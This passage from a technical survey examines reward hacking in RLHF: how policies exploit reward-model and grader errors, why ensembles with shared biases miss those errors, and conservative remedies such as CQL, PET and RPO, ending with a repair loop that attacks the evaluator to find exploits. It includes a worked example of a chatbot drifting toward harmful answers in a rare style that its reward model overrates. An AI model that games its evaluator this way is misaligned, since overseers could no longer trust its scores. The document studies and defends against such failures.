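Disagreement between reward models shows where the data leave the reward undetermined, but not whether a score they agree on is correct. If all five models score a cheating answer near 2.5, with a variance of 0.1, its effective reward at $\beta=1$ is 2.45. An honest answer with mean 2.0 and the same variance gets 1.95. The penalty lowers both by 0.05, so the cheating answer keeps its 0.5 advantage.

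Partly shared errors cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The mean of $K$ members then has an error variance of $\rho+(1-\rho)/K$, while the expected variance across the members' scores is only $1-\rho$.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean, 5 members | Error variance of the mean, unlimited members | Visible variance between members |
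|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ensemble barely reduces the error, and the disagreement between members understates it ninefold. Adding more members would not help. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, for policies trained with a KL penalty on the mean of $n$ independently trained reward models. As $n$ grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. That limiting policy is the ideal one if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the models share a bias, it is optimized for that bias.

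Eisenstein and colleagues found such biases even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. The share rose to roughly 50% in policies trained with reinforcement learning against the ensemble, and in three of the five policies trained against a single member. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

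Several methods rule out this problem by assumption. Banerjee and Gopalan assume that a reward model's errors average zero on every output and are independent between outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) assumes that the expected error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement between value estimates and the disagreement between annotators. Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in grid worlds. But the assumption would fail if annotators all preferred flattery, because they would agree and be wrong. Single-model penalties have the same weakness, because a model can overrate an output whose features are all familiar.

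Making an ensemble's members more diverse helps somewhat. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization test, using a single reward model lost 14.7% of comparisons. Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds lost 12.7%, and those with different pretraining seeds lost 10%. The real gain may be smaller, because the judge was trained on the same preference data and could share the members' errors. In reinforcement learning, this judge's scores often fell during optimization against ensembles with shared pretraining, but with different pretraining they fell only for the smallest reward models.

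The evidence on other forms of diversity is less direct. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then optimized a policy against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point, so using separate data exposed some errors. The two models shared their pretraining data, which may have hidden other errors.

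No experiment described here measures how much an ensemble gains from mixing model families, but one result suggests that mixing could help. When Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the policies with PaLM 2, a language model from another family that had not been trained on the preference data, it detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge did. Because PaLM 2 differed from the T5 judge in both family and training data, it is unclear which difference mattered.

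Changing the seed or model family also cannot remove an error that comes from the labels. The preferred summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so any model that fits those labels well may learn to favour longer summaries. An ensemble could detect this error only if some of its members were trained on labels without that bias.

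## Training the evaluator to underrate what the optimizer selects

Uncertainty penalties need an estimate of how wrong the evaluator might be, and they fail when that estimate is too small. Developers can also do without the estimate by running the optimizer against the evaluator and adding a term to the evaluator's training loss. This term lowers the scores of the outputs the optimizer prefers relative to outputs in the data. It corrects overrated outputs, but it also lowers the scores of good ones unless the data contain enough evidence in their favour.

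### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for policies that act over several steps. Their method (CQL) trains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. For a policy that writes a single answer, its objective reduces to

$$\min_{\hat r}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\hat r(y)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(\hat r(y)-\bar r(y))^2\big],$$

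where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\mu$ is the distribution of outputs in the dataset, and $\bar r(y)$ is the average reward recorded for output $y$. The squared term is ordinary regression towards the recorded rewards. The term in large brackets lowers the scores of outputs the policy produces and raises the scores of outputs in the data, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

In the *tabular* case, the evaluator can give every output its own score without affecting any other. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat r(y)$ to zero then gives

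$$\hat r(y)=\bar r(y)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right).$$

An output's score falls if the policy produces it more often than it appears in the data, and rises if the policy produces it less often. Suppose there are two outputs and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Output | Share of the data | Policy's probability | Change in score | Effect on the policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.44 | +0.04 |
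| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | −4.00 | −3.60 |

The policy's average score falls by about 3.56. In general, it falls by

$$\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right)=\alpha\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\mu(y))^2}{\mu(y)},$$

which is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. The divergence is never negative, so the policy's value is always underestimated unless the policy matches the data exactly. Here it is 7.11, and half of that is 3.56.

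CQL does not give a lower bound for every output, since A is now overrated by 0.44. But the policy can benefit from that overrating only by returning to outputs already in the data. CQL has shifted the gap between the two outputs by 4.44 points against B, so the policy gains from switching to B only if an error in B's favour is larger than that. An earlier version of the objective, without the term that raises the scores of outputs in the data, gives a lower bound for every output but underestimates the policy's value by more.

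The penalty does not depend on the recorded rewards, so B loses 4 points whether it is a cheat or a real improvement. Suppose the data correctly show that B is better than A by 1 point. If we train a separate evaluator against each possible policy and pick the policy with the highest value under its own evaluator, that policy chooses B only 19% of the time, up from 10% in the data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, this choice is equivalent to maximizing the recorded rewards minus a chi-squared penalty on the policy, which a later section covers. A neural network behaves differently because lowering one output's score also lowers the scores of similar outputs. Developers also need only samples from the data, not the probability of each output.

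### When the bound survives sampling error

The recorded averages $\bar r$ are themselves noisy. If they could overstate the policy's value by up to $\epsilon$, the estimate is still a lower bound provided that

$$\alpha\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\;\ge\;\epsilon.$$

In the example, offsetting an error of up to 1 point requires $\alpha\ge0.14$. For a policy close to the data that chooses B 12% of the time, the divergence is only 0.0044, and offsetting the same error would require $\alpha\ge225$. The theorem is therefore weakest for policies that differ little from the data, although their values are also the easiest to estimate. More data reduce $\epsilon$, so developers can use a smaller $\alpha$. If they leave $\alpha$ fixed, the penalty stays the same even when the evidence for B is overwhelming.

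The data must also contain every output that the policy can produce. If $\mu(y)=0$, no regression term holds the score of $y$ up, and in the tabular case the score falls without limit. Nearly all of a language model's answers are absent from the data, so their scores depend on how the evaluator generalizes. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

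The bound also requires the policy to change slowly. CQL lowers the scores of outputs that the current Q-function favours, so the bound can fail if the actual policy differs too much from the one the Q-function implies. For example, if the implied policy gives 1% probability to an output that is a million times rarer in the data, and otherwise resembles the data, the theorem applies only if the two policies differ on at most about 1% of their probability. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the policy with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of a rate commonly used for the Q-function.

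### Taking the lower of two estimates

A simpler protection was already standard when CQL appeared. In *clipped double Q-learning*, which Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced in 2018, the algorithm trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Its training target for an action is

$$R+\gamma\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards.

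Taking the minimum reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it. In the first section's example of 100 equally good outputs, the winner was overrated by about 2.5 on average. If each output gets the lower of two independent estimates, the winner is still overrated by about 1.4 on average.

Kumar and colleagues measured the error in several methods' value estimates for their own trained policies, using recorded data from a simulated hopping robot. Positive errors are overestimates.

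| Dataset | CQL | Minimum of 2 networks | Minimum of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert play | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed play | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium play | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

The overestimates are so large because each network's training target includes the networks' own estimates of later states, so errors feed back into training. A reward model that scores whole answers has no such feedback. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well taking a minimum works for reward models, where Coste and colleagues found that it helped. It does show that CQL underestimated values where even 20 networks overestimated them.

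### Searching for overrated designs

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to design problems, such as finding a protein that fluoresces brightly or a robot body that walks well. A network learns to predict a design's quality from past experiments, and an optimizer then adjusts a design to raise the prediction. The optimizer finds designs that the network overrates, the same problem that occurs in language-model training.

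Their method looks for such designs during training. It takes a design from the data, makes 50 small changes that each raise the predicted score, and trains the network to score the result lower and the original designs higher. After training, the optimizer also takes 50 steps, starting from the best known design, so it stays in the region where training has pushed the scores down. For a large enough $\alpha$, and under smoothness assumptions about the functions, the average predicted score of the designs found this way is no higher than their average true quality.

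On seven benchmark tasks, the method's average normalized score was 0.985. Plain optimization averaged 0.750 when it used one network's predictions, 0.829 with the minimum of an ensemble's predictions, and 0.852 with their mean. The gain came from the four tasks with continuous designs. On the three tasks with protein or DNA sequences, plain optimization did about as well. On one robot-body task, plain optimization scored 0.293, lower than the best design in the data, which scored 0.565.

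These scores make every method look somewhat better than it is, because each method submitted 128 designs and Trabucco and colleagues reported the true quality of the best one. That measure suits a designer who can test 128 candidates and needs only one good one. Training a language model has no such final selection step, so a policy that exploits the evaluator on most prompts fails even if some of its answers are excellent.

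### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, brought the approach to reward models trained on preferences. Their method, PET, solves

$$\min_{\hat r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_{\hat r}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]+w\,\mathcal L(\hat r),$$

where $V_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average score that the reward model $\hat r$ gives to a policy's outputs, and $\mathcal L$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data. The policy tries to score as far above the reference policy as it can, and the reward model tries to keep that margin small while still explaining the annotators' choices. The weight $w$ sets how much the preference data count. PET uses the margin over the reference policy because, as Zhu and colleagues showed, comparisons only give information about differences.

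Solving such a problem normally means training a policy against a reward model that keeps changing. PET avoids this by considering only best-of-N policies. For any set of $N$ samples, no selection rule can find an output with a higher $\hat r$ than picking the one with the highest $\hat r$. The best opponent is therefore best-of-N with the current reward model, which needs no training, and the inner maximization disappears. Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET repeats these steps:

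1. Sample $N$ answers to each prompt in a batch and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Subtract the score of an answer from the reference policy.
3. Add the weighted preference loss on a batch of comparisons.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the total.

The earlier example of sparse comparisons shows what this does. C won its only comparison with A, so maximum likelihood raises C's score above A's without limit. Suppose that the reference policy always answers A, that best-of-N always has both A and C to choose from, and that the single comparison has weight $w$. PET chooses the gap $g$ between C's score and A's to minimize

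$$\max(g,0)+w\ln(1+e^{-g}).$$

The solution is $g=\ln(w-1)$ if $w$ is above 2, and $g=0$ otherwise. With $w=10$ the gap is 2.2, and with $w=1$ the two answers tie. If C had won many comparisons, their combined weight would support a larger gap. PET thus penalizes weakly supported scores the most without computing an uncertainty. For the same reason, it leaves in place any error that the annotators reliably share, such as a preference for flattery.

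Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the single-policy kind. If the true reward lies within the family of functions that the reward model can represent, the policy PET selects is nearly as good as any best-of-N policy that the data cover well. With rewards between $-R$ and $R$, coverage coefficient $C$ and $n$ comparisons, the loss is at most

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{6\,\ell}}{4\sqrt n},$$

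where $\ell$ grows with the complexity of the reward model. Even with $C=1$, $\ell=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.05 for $R=1$ but about 86 for $R=5$, when no loss can exceed 10.

The PET experiments used Pythia models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The unoptimized policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

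| Samples per prompt ($N$) | Best-of-N, ordinary reward model | Best-of-N, PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better at every $N$, and raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% at $N=64$. Its results vary by about 2 points from one $N$ to the next with no clear trend, which suggests random variation of about that size. The ordinary reward model was still improving as $N$ grew, so best-of-N had not reached the point where true reward declines. PET evidently helped here by ranking summaries better, and the test gives little information about whether it prevents a decline.

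### Replacing the penalty with imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, solve almost the same problem but keep a KL penalty on the policy, with weight $\tau$. For any fixed reward model, the best policy then has a known formula, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$. Solving the formula for $\hat r$ turns every reward model into a policy, so developers can train the policy directly by minimizing

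$$-\eta\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\log\pi(y)]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The first term is ordinary supervised training on trusted answers, such as the preferred ones in the dataset, with $\eta$ setting its strength. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Together they form Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Underrating what the policy selects, relative to trusted answers, is the same as training the policy to make trusted answers more probable.

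They illustrate the difference with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a dataset with one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives the second answer zero probability, however it divides the rest. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while giving the worthless third answer half the time. The supervised term rules this out because it is lowest when the policy always gives the first answer.

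Results for RPO conflict. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters and report that RPO aligned them consistently better than DPO did. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 1-billion-parameter models, RPO did worse than DPO, scoring 34.0% against 38.8% on summarization and 93.5 against 95.0 on writing positive film reviews. Xu and colleagues were testing RPO as a competitor to their own method, but they used RPO's published code.

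Adam Fisch and colleagues proposed a closely related method, *reward-model distillation*, in 2024. It trains the policy so that the rewards implied by its probabilities match those of an explicit reward model, and a pessimistic version uses a family of reward models. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out that both distillation and RPO can solve the worst-case problem for certain families without storing every reward model in them.

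### Whether PET makes the KL penalty unnecessary

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward model needs no KL penalty. They tested this by training policies using PPO, both with and without the penalty.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (divergence) | Without: win rate (divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
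| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained on PET's. This is good evidence that PET removed the errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited on this task. It also shows that a large divergence did not indicate failure here. But the gain over the standard method, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, was only 0.6 points. When the judge compared PET's summaries directly with those of the standard method and five others, PET won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. PET's lead was clearer on film reviews, where the score is the true reward by construction. It scored 98.3, and DPO, the next best, scored 95.0.

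PET's theorem doesn't explain the PPO result. It covers best-of-N policies, and by the formula in the first section, best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.2 from the policy it samples from. PPO moved the policy to a divergence of 114, far outside the range PET searched for overrated answers. The reward model must have generalized well to the answers PPO reached, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would on another task.

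The sparse-comparison example also shows that finding the right pessimistic reward model is not always enough to find the right policy. When C's single win has a weight $w$ below 2, PET's solution scores A and C equally, so a policy that simply maximizes the score may choose C every time. The policy with the best worst-case value would choose C with probability $w/2$, or 5% of the time if $w=0.1$. A guarantee for the maximizing policy therefore depends on how it breaks ties. Liu, Lu and colleagues solve this problem with the KL penalty, which gives each reward model only one best policy. They prove that the best policy for the solved reward model is also the best policy in the worst case.

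Gupta, Fisch and colleagues provide some independent support for Xu and colleagues' doubts about KL divergence. They trained the evaluator and the policy against each other, with policies of up to 8 billion parameters. One version, PRPO, uses a reward model, and another, P3O, uses a model that compares two answers directly. Both kept a KL term. On summarization, an ordinary reinforcement learning method produced summaries much longer than those in the data, while PRPO and P3O settled at the average length of the preferred summaries. Yet the ordinary method's policy diverged less from the reference policy. Divergence measures how far a policy has moved, so a policy that moves slightly towards longer answers can end up worse than one that moves further to improve quality.

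PET shows that a KL penalty can be unnecessary, and even harmful, on one summarization task with small models. That is too little evidence for dropping it elsewhere. A weak penalty, like the one Coste and colleagues added to their pessimistic ensembles, seems the better default.

### When the proxy is only known to correlate with the true reward

PET relies on preference data to limit how far the reward model can lower a score. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume much less, only that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's behaviour. They then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward consistent with that correlation.

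Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the unknown part is lowest exactly where the policy has increased its probability most. This gives

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2},$$

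a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. For a given proxy score, the worst-case reward falls in a straight line as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rises, as in CQL's tabular solution. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2$ means that the policy pays only for the part of its movement that the proxy reward doesn't account for.

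Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 8. With $\rho=0.9$, the true reward improves by at least 0.93. With $\rho=0.4$, the bound is −1.03, so training could make the policy worse. In general, the bound is positive only if $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

Correlation on the reference policy's behaviour doesn't limit how bad the worst-case reward can be in regions the reference policy never visits. The probability ratio becomes infinite there, which in theory keeps the trained policy out. But a second network estimates the ratio, and Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies still visited unseen regions when that network had too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits. They excluded trajectories that reached unseen regions from the worst-case reward calculations and reported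 their frequency separately.

They tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language-model task with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter "true" reward model. It achieved better worst-case reward than an earlier method that penalizes only chi-squared divergence, and its true reward was competitive. Choosing the assumed correlation $\rho$ remains a problem because measuring it would require the true reward. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result in each setting. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. This procedure selects a value that works well in the calculation but doesn't show that the assumed correlation is correct.

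### Too much pessimism

These methods lower the scores of good discoveries as well as bad ones, so they can prevent a policy from learning much. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) trained CQL on a mix of expert and random play by simulated robots. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, performance fell. The data still contained expert moves, but they had become rare, and CQL's penalty is largest for policies that favour rare moves.

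They change the objective to lower the policy's value only once its divergence passes a threshold. In the two-output example, a threshold of 2 would reduce the total deduction from 3.56 to 2.56. However, the change adds the same constant to every action's score in a given state. This can matter over several steps, because it makes some states more attractive to reach. For an evaluator that scores whole answers, the constant would raise the scores of all answers to a prompt equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Their other remedy, grouping similar examples and sampling the rare groups more often during training, is easier to apply to such an evaluator.

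Trabucco and colleagues instead adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training. They set a limit on how far the average prediction for the optimizer's designs may exceed the average prediction for the data, and $\alpha$ increases only when the gap exceeds that limit. One limit worked for all the continuous tasks and another for all the discrete ones, so they did not need to tune it for each problem.

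Knowing more about the reward also helps. Liu, Sun and Zheng describe a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration in the traffic task. This excludes absurd worst cases and shows which features a policy neglects. The advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature the designers had left out.

With evaluators that compare two answers, pessimism can even push a policy towards unfamiliar outputs. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues give an example in which answer 1 always beats answer 2, and no one has compared answer 3 with either. A pessimistic policy must do well against any opponent under the least favourable preferences. The opponent can choose answer 3, which in the worst case beats answer 1, so the policy limits its worst-case loss by giving answer 3 half the time. Restricting the opponent to answers that the data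 cover fixes this. A reward model that scores each answer separately avoids the problem, because an unfamiliar answer gets a low score.

### Training against a moving or stronger optimizer

Training two systems against each other is often unstable. In the tied example, whenever C scores above A, best-of-N selects C and PET lowers its score. Once C scores below A, the single comparison slowly raises it again. The order keeps reversing, with C on top in about $w/2$ of the steps, so which answer scores highest in the finished reward model depends on when training stops. CQL's slow policy updates, PET's use of best-of-N, and P3O's comparison with an average of past policies all reduce this kind of instability.

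*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) leaves the reward model fixed and changes the policy's update instead. For each output, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip the sign of the output's advantage. An output counts for less in the update if a small change is enough. The method needs no ensemble or preference data, and it had a better win rate than the alternatives in most of the paper's summarization and instruction-following tests. It will still reinforce an output that the reward model overrates by a wide margin, because no small change would flip the sign.

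The bounds also hold only for the optimizer that the evaluator was trained against. Trabucco and colleagues deliberately gave the final optimizer the same number of steps as the search during training. Xu and colleagues used the same $N$ to train PET and to select answers, so their best-of-N results do not show how a reward model trained against best-of-64 would perform against best-of-10,000. Their PPO run is the only direct test of a much stronger optimizer, and it went well. A more capable policy makes the problem harder because it may produce exploits that were absent from the evaluator's training samples.

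Test accuracy was a poor guide to how Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models behaved under optimization. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. It trained reward models on inputs designed to fool them, then used those models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the strongest version of this training, the reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than an ordinary one did, so a developer choosing by test loss would have rejected it. But the policies trained with it drifted less from the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred them.

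All the language-model experiments used policies of roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly writing summaries or chat answers, and usually with another language model as the judge. The results can depend on the judge. On Gupta, Fisch and colleagues' helpfulness task, the judge preferred a non-pessimistic method to P3O in 67% of comparisons, but P3O did far better when the instructions specified concise as well as helpful answers. None of the experiments involved agents that could alter files or tests to raise their score.

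With a fixed dataset, an evaluator also cannot learn whether an output it marked down was an exploit or a discovery. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats reward learning as the same kind of contest, in which the policy searches for the reward model's largest error, but notes that the size of the error is unknown without human feedback. It therefore trains the reward model on all the human feedback collected so far, and in each round trains a new policy against that model to find the next exploit. Once people have labelled these exploits, the evaluator can lower their scores without also lowering the scores of good discoveries.

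## Finding exploitable errors and retraining the evaluator

People can label an output as an exploit or a discovery, but labels are expensive, so developers first have to find the outputs worth labelling. A fixed test set rarely contains them, because it represents the outputs that existed when developers collected it, and training then makes the policy produce more of whatever scores well.

### Low average error, high regret

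In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) study when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as different languages, and some styles will be rare in the training data. Suppose a refusal is worth 1, every harmful answer is worth 0, and one harmful style makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model scores everything correctly except that style, which it scores at 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximizes its score always answers in the harmful style and has a regret of 1. A random test set of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing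 no example of that style.

For a single prompt, a short argument shows how small the average error would have to be. Let $D(y)$ be output $y$'s share of the data and $\epsilon$ the reward model's average absolute error on the data, with true rewards between 0 and 1. If the policy chooses $\hat y$ over the best output $y^*$, then $\hat y$ has at least as high a score, so the lost reward is at most $|e(\hat y)|+|e(y^*)|$. Each error contributes to the average in proportion to its output's share, which gives

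$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{\min_y D(y)}.$$

If the rarest output makes up 0.1% of the data, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar bound for tasks with several steps and show that it is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. Any particular hundred-word answer has a probability far below one in a trillion, so no realistic amount of training could make the error small enough for such a guarantee.

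Changing the mix of data does not always help. If there are more than 1,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up less than 0.1% of the data, whatever the developer collects. Fluri and colleagues also extend the result to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reference policy gives some bad answers a low enough probability.

These worst-case results show that a reward model could have a low test error and still lead to a terrible policy, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues call the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

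### How well test accuracy predicts training results

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted total.

They screened 52 models as graders, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the trained policies as reference judges, and their verdicts on a fixed set of answers were the standard for each grader's accuracy. The table shows results on the hard medical questions. F1 combines precision with the share of met criteria that the grader recognizes.

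| Grader used in training | F1 against reference judges | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | not available |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges equally well, but training with one doubled the 8B policy's score and training with the other halved it. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the drop. The weakest grader, LFM2 24B, helped the 8B policy a little but badly harmed the 1.7B policy, whose answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

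Most of the inexpensive graders did well. Gemma 4 26B costs about \$0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with \$133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the three subjects, 8B policies trained with Gemma scored 1.0 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best grader tested, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. Always choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy cut grading costs by 99.7% and left an average gap of 2.7 points. But on the full set of medical questions, the gap was 6.2 points, and the policy gained less than half of the available improvement.

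These savings have two caveats. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results. They also never trained a policy with a reference judge, so nobody knows how much better the more expensive grading would have been.

Their analysis also shows that test accuracy helped to rank the graders that worked but did not predict that the Qwen3 8B grader would fail badly. Without that grader, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of grader. When they included it and looked only at the 8B policies, no single measure accounted for more than about 10%.

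The study was not designed to detect reward hacking. On the legal and financial questions, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. The longer answers may have been more thorough, or the policies may have learned that graders reward length. The reference judges could also be biased toward longer answers.

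Other studies also find that an evaluator's accuracy only loosely predicts training results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and those with at least 92% improved it, so large differences do matter. But they also report that a much more accurate answer checker improved training by only 0.8 points, and that a checklist judge trained better policies than specialized reward models that had scored higher on a standard accuracy test. In another case, a policy exploited a reward model even though the model had resisted direct attacks on its inputs.

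### Why error rates change during training

An evaluator's error rate is an average over the outputs it scores, so it can change even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of obviously wrong answers and 60% of convincing wrong ones. If 90% of the policy's wrong answers are obvious at first, the false accept rate is 10.5%. Training removes the obviously wrong answers fastest because they earn the least reward. Once 30% of the remaining wrong answers are obvious, the false accept rate rises to 43.5%. If the grader accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, $J$ falls from 0.80 to 0.47.

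Gupta and Joshi report a change of this kind for a language-model grader that works without an answer key. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on easy ones. If the 17% and 49% figures applied to the same set of answers, $J$ would be −0.32, and training would make the policy worse. However, the experiment compared different models rather than following one policy through training.

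Some evidence comes from training itself. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, which used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising.

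Error rates don't always drift. The share of false accepts stayed steady in Zhang's small coding models, so a developer has to measure drift for the particular policy and evaluator.

### The repair loop

A policy trained against an evaluator is a good tool for finding that evaluator's errors. In the example of the rare harmful style, a person labelling random outputs would need to check about 1,000 to see it once. After optimization, the policy produces it almost every time. A typical repair loop uses this as follows:

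1. Sample outputs from the current policy, or train a separate policy to attack the evaluator.
2. Search for outputs with a high proxy reward and a probably low true reward, for example those on which two evaluators disagree.
3. Label them using people, a stronger model or a check against a known solution.
4. Add the labelled outputs to the training data and retrain the evaluator, or rewrite the test that accepted them.
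5. Confirm that the new evaluator still accepts honest work.
6. Search again from the beginning, because the repair may have left other exploits open or created new ones.

New labels are the main difference from PET, but they also limit the loop, since it can only repair errors that the labeller recognizes.

Recognizing errors may become harder as policies improve. Zhang tested how well language models could tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a wrong one 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself (guessing would give 50%). The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger writer. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second frontier model graded each other's programs, they did about equally badly, so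 using another model of similar ability did not solve the problem.

### Training reward models on adversarial outputs

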